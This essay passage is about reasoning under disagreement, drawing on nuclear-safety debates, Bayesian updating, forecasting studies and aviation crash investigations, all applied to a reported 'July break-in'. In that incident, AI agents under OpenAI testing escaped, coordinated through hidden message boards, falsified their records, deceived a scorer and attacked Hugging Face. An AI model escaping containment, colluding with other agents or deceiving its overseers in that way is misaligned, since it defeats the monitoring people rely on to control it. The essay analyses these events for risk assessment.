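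Even experts may not revise their predictions when an accident gives them a chance to check them. Before 2011, a commonly cited estimate was that a working reactor would have a severe accident once in 100,000 years. *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, by the sociologist Downer (2014), collects figures that put the historical rate of serious meltdowns between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600 years of reactor operation. Yet most governments and regulators went on trusting the calculations after Fukushima. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) identifies four arguments that let them do so. Each has a close parallel in the debate about the July break-in.

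| Defence | Version used after Fukushima | Parallel for the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive: the assessment did not fail | The tsunami was larger than the designers had to plan for, so the plant did as well as anyone had promised | OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on purpose, so the break-in is no evidence that they don't work |
| Relevance: one failure has no bearing on other assessments | Fukushima was an old reactor under lax Japanese regulation | The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and other companies are more careful |
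| Compliance: the assessment was sound, but people broke the rules | The plant's operator had covered up breaches of safety regulations | The agents got out because staff neglected basic security |
| Redemption: the assessment was flawed, but experts have fixed it | Regulators reviewed their plants and took more account of flooding | OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time |

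Downer concedes that all four contain some truth, and that good scientists don't drop a theory at the first contrary result. If an amateur measures water boiling at 98 degrees, the thermometer is probably faulty. But when people have an explanation ready for every failure, no failure can count as evidence against their view.

The interpretive defence is the weakest of the four. Deciding how large a tsunami to plan for is part of assessing a plant's safety, so an unexpectedly large one reveals a mistake in the assessment. Similarly, somebody at OpenAI had to judge whether the test environment could hold models with their safeguards lowered. The July break-in showed that this judgement was wrong, although it did not test the safeguards on ChatGPT.

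The relevance defence has a bad history. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the Soviet design later involved at Chernobyl. After Chernobyl, Western officials called it a Soviet accident, not a nuclear one. The reactors at Fukushima were an American design that 23 plants in the United States were still using. In the July incident, some of the agents ran on a model already available to the public. Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during a test. Still, the defence is worth considering in OpenAI's case, because the instructions and software of its public product seem to make such attacks far rarer.

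Downer answers the compliance defence by arguing that people sometimes break rules, and that an assessment which assumes they won't is as faulty as one that miscounts earthquakes. He adds that even the most detailed rules need interpretation, so there may be no clear line between following them and breaking them. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and judged that the test did not need to stop. Anyone who argues that testing dangerous models is safe because people are watching has to allow for decisions like that one.

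Nuclear regulators can show that they have corrected a known error, but not how many unknown ones remain. In OpenAI's timeline, for example, the repairs that wiped the agents' first message board dealt with what the staff had found, but the agents had a new board a day after testing resumed. The monitoring OpenAI has added since may be far better, but replaying the July attack can show only that the monitoring would catch that attack.

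All four of these arguments protect confidence in a technology. People who fear the technology have equivalents, which Downer does not list. They can call it luck when a safeguard works, or suspect that an AI system is hiding something when it behaves well. These explanations are sometimes correct too, but a reader who always has one available is in the same position as the nuclear regulators. Downer's own view avoids this problem, because several decades with as few meltdowns as the experts calculated would count against it.

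Experts who use these defences may be honest. Downer thinks some nuclear advocates mislead people, but that honest experts can also reach very different conclusions from the same data. Estimates of the deaths caused by Chernobyl range from 4,000 to 985,000. Researchers have to choose a theory of how radiation harms the body, estimate how much of it escaped, and decide which illnesses to blame on it. They make many of these choices early in a study, where few readers will notice them, and slight preferences at each step can add up to a large difference. Anyone who estimates how much worse the July break-in could have been faces similar choices about the target, the agents' persistence and the speed of the response.

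### Checks on one's own reading

Trying hard to be fair doesn't help much. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. Students told to be as objective and unbiased as possible were as biased as before. The researchers told other students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This removed both the bias in how students rated the two studies and the reported polarization. Only the polarization finding depends on the kind of self-reports that Miller criticised.

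A reader can test their reading of an incident by imagining that the same source had used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. METR's team concluded from the agents' records, some of them unreliable, that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. The opposite conclusion would be that the agents sincerely believed Hugging Face was part of the test. If METR had concluded that, readers who now cite it confidently should ask whether they would have brought up the unreliable records, and those who now dismiss the review should ask whether they would have quoted it.

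Sometimes the two versions of a report deserve different treatment. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its public product is much safer than the version it tested. If it had reported no difference, it would have been admitting something that hurt it, and people are right to find such admissions more credible. The check requires that readers can give a reason of this kind and also apply it to companies they like.

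Hiding a technology's name is another way to detect bias. In the German study, attitudes to AI stopped mattering once neutral labels replaced the words "artificial intelligence". An American experiment had a similar result with nuclear power. Players of a computer game chose a mix of energy sources, and in about half the games the researchers called the sources "Technology 1", "Technology 2" and so on. Players who could not see the names built the equivalent of 40 more nuclear reactors, according to Naked Capitalism's *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* (2019). Carnegie Mellon University reports that both groups saw how many people had died in the worst accident involving each technology.

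A reader can imagine that the incident involved Anthropic, a Chinese company or a university laboratory instead of OpenAI, and see whether their verdict changes. An editor can test this properly by removing the names from a summary before asking colleagues what they think of the conduct it describes. This is closer to the experiments, in which people did not know the names. Nobody has shown that imagining a different name works as well.

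Names also carry information. A player who builds fewer reactors after seeing the word "nuclear" may be thinking of radioactive waste, which a death count leaves out. A reader may judge OpenAI more harshly than a university because OpenAI had received several warnings. If the verdict changes with the name, the reader should try to write down the fact that justifies the change. Once the anonymous version includes that fact, changing the name should no longer change the verdict.

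The remaining check is to ask what outcome would have counted against one's view. Downer describes a reassurance that fails this check. After Fukushima, people cited American government analyses that showed no risk to Tokyo. The software behind those analyses could not simulate any threat more than 50 miles from the plant. Tokyo is further away than that, so the software would have shown no risk to the city however bad the accident became. Similarly, a lack of alerts from OpenAI's automated monitors would have been no evidence that the July tests were under control, because the company had not applied those monitors to the tests.

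The main lessons people drew from the July break-in can all pass this check if the people who hold them are willing to be specific.

| Lesson | An outcome that would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| Developers are losing control of their agents | Investigators find that a person directed the attack, or that the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the test |
| OpenAI neglected ordinary security | The agents get through strong isolation, with monitors running and staff responding promptly |
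| The alarm serves a bid for regulation | The largest AI companies oppose the costly rules that follow from it |
| Defenders need open models | Commercial models help Hugging Face's staff without delay |

People tend to present the first two lessons as rivals, but each held up when tested against evidence that could have contradicted it.

If a reader cannot think of any outcome that would have counted against their view, the incident does not support that view, because they would have said the same whatever had happened. The view may still be true. No experiment described here tested this check, so the case for it is purely logical. It is also easy to cheat once the reader knows which outcomes did not occur, so it is more honest to write the answer down before the next piece of evidence arrives. For example, anyone with a firm opinion about whether the set-up or the training caused the July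 break-in could record now what result of a future experiment would change their mind.

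## Working out how far one incident should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives exactly how far an incident should change someone's confidence in a claim, if they can supply two numbers. The first is how confident they were before the incident. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

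The rule is simplest with odds. Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9, and someone who gives it 90% puts them at 9 to 1. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose two readers are considering the claim that AI companies cannot reliably contain the agents they test. They agree that an incident like the July break-in had a 30% chance of happening in 2026 if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The reader who was 10% confident in the claim before the incident goes from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. The reader who was 90% confident goes from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%.

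Both readers triple their odds, but one gains 15 percentage points and the other only six. So a columnist whose estimate hardly changes after an incident may still have taken it into account. If the ratio is 1, neither reader should change their estimate, and if it is below 1, both should become less confident.

Five separate incidents, each with a ratio of 3, would take the doubtful reader from 10% to 96%. Five articles about the same incident should not, but a reader who becomes a little more alarmed after each one can easily reach the same level of belief. OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's account and METR's review all describe one break-in, so each should count only for the information it adds to the others.

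### How one event can push two readers apart

Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio for a claim cannot move their beliefs in it in opposite directions. But some beliefs have more than one part, and people can agree about how the evidence bears on each part and still disagree about the whole. For example, the contained breakdown in Plous's experiment reassured supporters of a technology and alarmed its opponents. The risk of a catastrophe depends on both how often the technology breaks down and how often the safeguards then fail.

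Suppose that breakdowns are either frequent, with a 50% chance of one in a given year, or rare, with a 5% chance. The safeguards are either strong, and fail 1% of the time, or weak, and fail 50% of the time. A supporter of the technology thinks there is a 95% chance that breakdowns are frequent and a 90% chance that the safeguards are strong. An opponent puts these chances at 10% and 5%.

The supporter's expected number of breakdowns a year is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.478. The supporter's average chance that the safeguards fail is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50%, or 5.9%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of catastrophe of 2.8%. The same steps give the opponent 0.095 breakdowns a year, a 47.6% chance of failure and a yearly risk of 4.5%.

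Both readers then see one breakdown, which the safeguards contain. A breakdown is ten times as likely if breakdowns are frequent than if they are not, so both multiply their odds on "frequent" by 10. Strong safeguards contain a breakdown 99% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time, so both multiply their odds on "strong" by 1.98.

| | Supporter before | Supporter after | Opponent before | Opponent after |
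|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns are frequent | 95% | 99.5% | 10% | 52.6% |
| Safeguards are strong | 90% | 94.7% | 5% | 9.4% |
| Expected breakdowns a year | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.095 | 0.287 |
| Average chance that safeguards fail | 5.9% | 3.6% | 47.6% | 45.4% |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 2.8% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 13.0% |

Both readers now think it more likely that breakdowns are frequent and that safeguards are strong. The supporter already expected breakdowns, so the main lesson was that the safeguards had worked. The opponent had thought breakdowns were rare, but learned that they probably happen much more often, and still doesn't trust the safeguards.

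Careful people can move apart after one event, but in this example their estimates would converge again after enough of them. If one contained breakdown happened every year, the opponent's estimate would peak at about 19% after the second and then fall. After ten, the opponent would put the yearly risk at 1.0% and the supporter would put it at 0.5%.

The example also assumes that the safeguards stopped the breakdown. It is much less clear what limited the harm in the July break-in, because much of the attack had ended, for unknown reasons, before Hugging Face shut the agents out. If the breakdown in the example had stopped by luck, it would be no evidence about the safeguards. The supporter's estimate would then rise from 2.8% to 2.9%, and the opponent's would rise to 13.6%. So a supporter who finds the July break-in reassuring needs to show that somebody's precautions contained it.

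### Reasonable divergence and convenient excuses

Many psychologists have treated polarization as irrational. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) gave examples where it follows from Bayes' rule. In the simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. Neither has reasoned badly, although one of them is wrong about who is playing white.

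People who agree about how the evidence arises can diverge only if the evidence also depends on something besides the claim, and they disagree about that other factor. In the chess game, that factor is the colour of Smith's pieces. Jern and colleagues suggested that in Plous's experiment it might be a general view of technology. Supporters may have assumed that a safe plant has breakdowns but contains them, while opponents may have assumed that a safe plant has none. Jern and colleagues claimed only that the experiment could not rule out this reasoning, not that participants had used it.

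The researchers also tested whether people diverge when they should. They showed 417 people recruited online a chart of how common four diseases were. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants had to say which class a patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. For some, one result named the most common disease in the class they already favoured, and the other named a very rare disease in the other class. The result naming the rare disease was probably false, so these participants should have become more confident in the class they favoured.

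When the researchers pointed out that the two tests could not both be right and asked which one was, 43% of this group became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident (40%). So people's starting beliefs affected how they responded, in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but many people did not follow the rule. The participants also had no stake in the diseases, so the result is weak evidence about people who have spent years arguing about AI.

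One objection is that this kind of model can be used to justify almost any reaction, because after an incident people can nearly always think of an extra assumption that would make their response correct. Jern and colleagues produced two different models that would justify how participants reacted in the 1979 death penalty experiment. They replied that some reactions can't be justified under any assumptions. For example, a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green cannot be following Bayes' rule.

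This reply becomes a useful test when applied to the worked example. The year could have gone in three ways, and Bayes' rule determines each reader's estimate of the yearly risk after each.

| What happens during the year | Supporter (2.8% before) | Opponent (4.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| A breakdown that the safeguards contain | 1.8% | 13.0% |
| A breakdown that they fail to contain | 21.2% | 14.3% |

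Weighted by how likely each reader thinks each outcome is, these later estimates average out to the estimate that reader started with. So if the supporter finds a contained breakdown reassuring, they have to accept that a failure would be very alarming. An opponent who is alarmed by the same breakdown has to take some reassurance from a quiet year. Someone who would have become more worried about AI whether or not the July break-in happened is in the gambler's position.

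An opponent who uses the model to defend their conclusion also has to concede that the safeguards now look a little better, and a supporter has to concede that breakdowns are at least as common as they thought. People can't claim that the model supports them if they refuse these concessions, or if they thought of its second part only after the incident, when they needed it. Researchers can reduce this freedom to add parts afterwards by fitting the models to measured beliefs, as *Rational Irrationality* proposes for disagreements about climate change.

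Even when both sides reason honestly, the same evidence should rarely move their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues took the belief structures that allow divergence and assigned them random probabilities, 20,000 times for each simulation. Beliefs diverged in between 4.8% and 11.7% of the trials. Anyone who claims that both sides were right to move apart after an incident therefore has to show why it is one of these unusual cases.

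Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends a different habit, which is to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. He imagines Cebes, who doubts that the soul is immortal, listening to Socrates argue that it is. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he dislikes its conclusion, he is dogmatic. But if his doubt makes him look harder and he finds a real flaw, his objection is as good as anyone else's would be.

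A similar search can uncover other explanations for a fact. Someone who doubts that AI companies are bad at containing agents may look for another reason why the July break-in happened, and find a good one. Suppose this explanation raises their estimate of the chance of such an incident if the claim is false from 10% to 20%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and a 10% belief in the claim rises to 14% instead of 25%. They have used Bayes' rule correctly, but they probably would not have looked for the other explanation if the incident had supported their view.

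So over time, people collect many objections to the other side's evidence and few to their own. Kelly thinks that someone who is unaware of this habit can still be reasonable, because people can only go by the evidence they have. Those who know about it should lower their confidence in beliefs that it has probably favoured. It is hard to say by how much, but they can also correct the imbalance directly. A security engineer who has worked hard to explain the agents' behaviour by their set-up could spend as much time asking whether such agents would have got past a better set-up.

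Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, goes further and argues that polarization can be rational even when people can see it coming. When he had books by Thomas Piketty and Steven Pinker on his shelf, he could predict that one would make him gloomier about the economic system and the other more cheerful. A standard Bayesian couldn't predict this, because a Bayesian who expected the next book to raise their estimate would already have raised it. Dorst points out that models like the one by Jern and colleagues share this limitation, since an outsider may be able to predict that two people will diverge, but the two people can't.

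His explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous in only one direction. For example, a player might see a few letters and some gaps and have to judge whether they can form a word. If she finds a word, she is certain that there is one, but if she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is none or she missed it. If half the puzzles have an answer and she finds half of those, her confidence jumps from 50% to 100% in a quarter of the puzzles. In the others it should fall to 33%, which would balance the rises exactly. But if she is unsure what her failure means and lowers it only to 45%, her average confidence rises to about 59%. Dorst proves that a series of such steps can polarize people predictably even though each step should be expected to make them more accurate.

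Investigators who search agents' records for hidden misbehaviour may be in the same position. A disguised command is clear evidence, but a clean record could mean either that the agent behaved well or that its disguise worked. Investigators are likely to become more worried as they read more records. But the player would have no good reason to stop at 45% if she knew how often she missed words, and investigators can find out how often they miss disguised commands by planting some in a sample of records and counting how many their colleagues find. Dorst's theory is a good reason not to call every predictable shift irrational, but also to measure the ambiguity where possible.

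### Why surprise matters

The more someone expected an incident, the less it can change their beliefs. By Bayes' rule, if they gave an event a 90% chance, seeing it happen can multiply the probability of any of their beliefs by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. A belief they considered 10% likely could rise to only about 11%. If they had given the event a 5% chance, a belief could become up to 20 times as probable.

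Some security practitioners say they were not surprised that AI companies' agents escaped. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, head of the security firm Horizon3.ai, said his company had seen similar breakouts since 2019, when a prototype left a co-founder's home network and began scanning other systems. He said the AI labs' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners. Evan Peña of the firm Armadin described an agent that tried to break out of a basic test because it reasoned that the answer might be outside.

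Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July break-in, had the opposite experience. She listed five things she had been very wrong about at the start. She had assumed a few agents had broken out separately, not that hundreds were working together. She had suspected the reports of agents leaving notes for one another were garbled. She had thought the agents wanted the answers to their tests, and she had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another or to work so hard at falsifying their records.

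These reactions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different events. Antani and Peña had already seen single agents try to leave a test, so another escape should barely have changed their minds about whether agents do that. Neither described hundreds of agents dividing up the work, and both spoke at a conference in early August, weeks before METR published its findings. If they had also expected cooperation on that scale, they could reasonably be unsurprised by the whole incident, but a prototype from 2019 does not show that they expected it.

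The ceiling applies to people on every side. AI safety researchers who had long thought such an incident nearly certain cannot treat it as dramatic confirmation of their views. They may deserve credit for the prediction, and other people may have good reason to trust them more, but they learned little when it came true.

A surprising event can justify a large change of mind, but its surprise doesn't determine which belief should change. Any particular lottery result is extremely surprising, but it is equally improbable whether or not the newsreader announcing it is left-handed, so it is no evidence about the newsreader. Cotra's list also compares what she found with what she had imagined in late July, when she already knew that a break-in had happened, so it shows how much she learned from the investigation rather than how unlikely she would have thought the whole incident in June.

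Even experts may need to revise their beliefs differently after the same result, because they started with different expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a coding benchmark on which forecasters had expected scores near 90%, but the models scored nearer 80%. It suggests that forecasters as a group should not change their views much, though some individuals should, depending on what they had believed.

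### Agreeing on tests before the findings arrive

Hindsight bias makes people misremember how surprised they were, so they should record their expectations before an inquiry reports. Each person first splits their belief into claims that evidence could support or weaken separately. For each claim, they then write down how likely a possible finding would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Finally, people who disagree choose findings that would shift each person's belief.

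A reader could split the claim that developers are losing control of their agents into how often agents leave their test environments, how often someone stops them before they do serious harm, and whether they hide what they are doing from people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly gives forecasters separate questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and about smaller harms.

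Suppose a worried reader gives the claim a 60% chance and an unworried reader gives it 10%. They consider two possible findings from further work on the July break-in. One is that the agents tried to deceive OpenAI's staff as well as the automatic scorer. The other is that similar agents get out unnoticed when the test is repeated with strong isolation and working monitors.

| Finding | Reader | Its chance if the claim is true | Its chance if the claim is false | Belief if it occurs | Belief if it does not |
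|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to deceive staff | Worried | 40% | 10% | 86% | 50% |
| Agents tried to deceive staff | Unworried | 15% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| Agents escape a well-defended test | Worried | 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Agents escape a well-defended test | Unworried | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |

If the readers skipped this exercise and an inquiry then found that the agents had deceived staff, the worried reader would probably accuse the other of ignoring the finding. The table shows that the unworried reader never thought it would reveal much. They can argue about how much it would reveal in advance, when neither knows whom the answer will help. The repeated test is a better test for them to agree on, because both have committed to changing their beliefs a lot if the agents escape and noticeably if they don't.

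The percentages are guesses, and someone can cheat by choosing numbers so close together that no finding would change their view. But they would have to do this openly, and it is useful for the other side to know that their view won't change. Trying a range of numbers also helps. If every plausible pair gives a ratio between 2 and 5, readers know which way to adjust their belief, even if they can't say exactly how far.

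*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest attempt to do this for AI risk. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. They asked the groups to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would most change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Events would settle most of the questions by 2030.

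The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the sceptics spent 80. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen only from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

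The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups also tended to need different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

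The study had 22 participants, whom the researchers selected because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how ordinary readers would respond. It also asked about an event that may be decades away, and most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. When the question covered a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. A question about why one break-in happened should be easier to test, because the records already exist and people can repeat the experiment.

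Later results have not settled which side had the better judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked back at forecasts that 169 people made in a related 2022 project. On 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters and experts both raised their expectations of how much AI will affect society by 2040 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Bayes' rule predicts that people will move in the same direction like this when they broadly agree about what the evidence means.

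Scientists who design tests with their opponents rarely report that one side clearly won either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked this way reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify as either. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. That would be a good result for an AI incident. The security engineer and the AI safety researcher might find that isolation is enough for some models but not for others.

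A test also needs wording that both sides will still accept once they know the answer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters put a 7% chance on anyone confirming before 2027 that the July agents copied any of OpenAI's model weights out of the company. That question has a specific event and a deadline, though people would still need to decide whose confirmation counts. The 2023 crux about METR is harder to apply. A concerned participant might count the July agents' takeover of an internal service and their second message board as acquiring resources and resisting removal, while a sceptic could reply that the agents had not copied themselves or avoided a shutdown. They would have found it easier to agree on a definition in 2023, before either knew which definition would support their side.

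## Reading official reports that contradict each other

People who agree on a test in advance still need somebody to report the result. After an accident, that is usually an official investigator, who has seen wreckage and recordings that outsiders cannot examine. But investigators sometimes contradict each other, and readers can quote whichever report they like. The investigators in the four cases below disagreed for different reasons, and knowing the reason helps a reader decide how much of each report to believe.

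### EgyptAir 990: findings that suited each country

EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, about half an hour after leaving New York for Cairo. All 217 people aboard died. Egypt had the right to investigate because the plane, a Boeing 767, was registered there and came down in international waters. It handed the inquiry to the NTSB, the American board that later investigated the Tempe crash, and sent its own team to take part.

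The two countries agree on most of the sequence. The captain left for the toilet at 1:48 a.m., while the relief first officer, from the flight's second crew, sat in the right-hand seat. About a minute and a half later, somebody disconnected the autopilot, the throttles moved back to idle and the plane went into a steep dive. The relief first officer quietly said "I rely on God" in Arabic, 11 times in all. The captain came back asking what was happening. The recorder showed that the plane's two elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, then moved in opposite directions. Somebody cut off the fuel to both engines, and the captain called out, "Pull with me."

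The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP* (2002) attributed the crash to the relief first officer's inputs to the controls. The board studied four kinds of mechanical failure in depth. Three of them involved two failed actuators on one elevator. At the plane's speed, such a failure would have driven the elevator about 6° nose-down and held it there, but the recorder showed only about 3.6°. Nine seconds after the captain returned, both elevators began to move nose-up together, which a jammed elevator could not have done. The fourth failure, a jammed and broken control cable, matched the recording for a few seconds at most.

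The board also considered the relief first officer's behavior. The throttles had moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, and he made no attempt to stop the dive. His voice stayed calm, while the captain's rose in pitch by about 65%. Translators first rendered his phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell, but later amended it. Egyptian officials explained that people use the phrase in everyday tasks. The board relied on his calm rather than the meaning of his words, so the correction barely weakens its argument. It never determined why he acted, so anyone who cites the report as an official finding of suicide is claiming more than the board found.

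The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* based its argument on broken parts. Rivets had sheared in three of the cranks that connect the controls to the right elevator, two in one direction and one in the other, and the authority thought a single impact with the water could not have done this. In one actuator, a pin had broken and a spring had slipped over its guide. The authority thought it plausible that two jammed actuators had pushed the right elevator down and that the pilots had then worked together to save the plane. It suggested they had cut off the fuel because that is the first step in the checklist for restarting an engine in flight. It also thought the right elevator might have broken off during the dive, in which case the recorded split between the two elevators would not show that the pilots were working against each other.

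The NTSB conceded that nobody could tell from the wreckage alone whether an actuator had jammed. It thought the impact or the recovery of the wreckage had probably broken the rivets, and that the displaced spring still had enough room to move. Both sides cited an earlier accident, in which a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh. Egypt pointed out that the NTSB had spent over four years on that case even though the suspect valve showed no physical sign of a jam, and argued that it should therefore have pursued the visibly damaged valve in this case. The NTSB cited tests from the Pittsburgh case, in which hardened steel always left marks when it jammed, and argued that the spring would also have left marks if it had caused a jam.

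The NTSB has the better evidence about whether a jam caused the dive, because any explanation has to fit the recorded movements second by second. Egypt had grounds for some of its complaints about the tests. It found that the simulator differed from the plane in several important ways, and that an aircraft tested on the ground did not behave exactly as Boeing's data predicted. But a jam would match the elevators' first movement only if the aerodynamic forces were about 79% greater than the NTSB assumed, and flight tests had confirmed the NTSB's figures at that speed.

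The Egyptian and American findings on EgyptAir 990 each suited the country that made them. Egypt cleared a pilot of its state airline and suspected an American plane, while the NTSB blamed the pilot and cleared the plane. This is a good reason to check both reports carefully, but it does not show which is wrong, since almost any cause would have suited one country or the other. The reports share a lot of evidence, because Egypt took much of its factual information from the NTSB's files. They therefore have more in common than the trade journalist Learmount suggested in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990*, where he wrote that the two interpretations converge only on the flight path.

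### Ethiopian Airlines 302: how much to include besides the main cause

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Just after take-off, the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, began to give false readings. These readings indicated that the nose was dangerously high, so flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

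Ethiopia's investigators, the NTSB and France's BEA all accept that MCAS, acting on false readings, contributed to the 2019 Boeing 737 crash in Ethiopia, but they disagreed about what else to name. The NTSB took part because Boeing is American, and the BEA had extracted the data from the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, records that Ethiopia's only probable cause was the repeated action of MCAS on false readings, and that all ten of its contributing factors concerned Boeing or the system's design. The NTSB wanted the report to cover the crew and the airline as well, as did the BEA in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

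| Subject | Ethiopia | NTSB | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The only probable cause | A cause | Agreed with Ethiopia's analysis |
| Crew | Not among the causes or contributing factors | Poor use of trim and thrust was also a cause | Inadequate actions and poor coordination played a role, especially before MCAS first acted |
| Sensor | Cause unproven, with electrical faults not ruled out | Struck by an object, most likely a bird | Struck by an object, citing the manufacturer's tests |
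| Airline | Not among the contributing factors | Had not prepared its crews for the failure | Sent out the new information without checking that crews understood it |

The evidence about the crew is fairly clear. They left the engines at take-off power, and the plane exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. When MCAS first pushed the nose down, the captain pulled back on the controls with at least 100 pounds of force but used the electric trim, which could have relieved that force, for only two seconds. The crew later switched off the trim motor, as Boeing's guidance prescribed. By then the plane was flying so fast that turning the trim wheel by hand would have taken too much force and time.

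It is harder to say what Boeing could expect of a crew in that position. The NTSB concluded that the crew could have recovered the plane by following the existing procedures. Ethiopia replied, in effect, that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem without examining how they would cope with the accompanying alarms. Both points can be true, since a better response might have saved the plane even though a designer should not have relied on one. The BEA's own account supports Ethiopia here, because it describes a first officer with about 300 hours of flying experience who seemed overwhelmed from the first alarm.

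The dispute over the sensor depended on tests by its manufacturer, Collins Aerospace. Collins concluded that only an impact could explain the false readings, and that a bird had most likely broken off the vane. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reports that investigators twice walked an area about 3,000 feet long beside the runway and found neither a bird nor a vane. Staff who guard the runway against birds also reported no remains. But the runway is about 12,400 feet long, and the same staff normally remove dead animals at once, so a later search might well find nothing even after a bird strike.

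Ethiopia also objected that Collins had not analysed several electrical faults, such as damaged wiring and interference. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but not evidence that any of these faults occurred. The manufacturer's explanation, that a bird hit the sensor, is better supported, but the main lesson is much the same under either explanation. Software that can push a plane's nose down should not depend on a single sensor.

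The three bodies also disagreed about what Boeing had told pilots. In its later comments, the NTSB called Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. The passage of Boeing's bulletin that SKYbrary quotes describes repeated nose-down movements and how to stop them, but it doesn't name MCAS. So pilots had been told about the symptoms, but not necessarily about the system that caused them.

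Even a careful summary can get such details wrong. SKYbrary says that MCAS needed the autopilot to be engaged, while the Ethiopian report explains that MCAS works only when the autopilot is off. The summary would badly mislead someone judging the captain's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot.

The investigators also argued over how to publish their disagreement. International rules require the country leading an investigation to send a draft to the other participants, then either include the substance of their comments or, if they ask, append the comments. In December 2022 Ethiopia instead published its report with links to documents that the other bodies considered outdated or wrong. The NTSB (2022) put its comments on its own website four days later, and the BEA followed in January. *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (The Jakarta Post, 2023) reports that the NTSB's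 chair, Jennifer Homendy, called it unprecedented that the agency had no chance to review the final version. The NTSB had attached Egypt's reply to the NTSB's report on EgyptAir 990, so readers could find both sides in one place, but readers of Ethiopia's report have to look elsewhere for the latest objections and may not know they exist.

### Chernobyl: one committee, two conclusions

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reached two different conclusions about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Its first report, published that year, relied mainly on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna in August. The group recognised that the reactor had design weaknesses, but it put most emphasis on operators who had broken rules while preparing a test.

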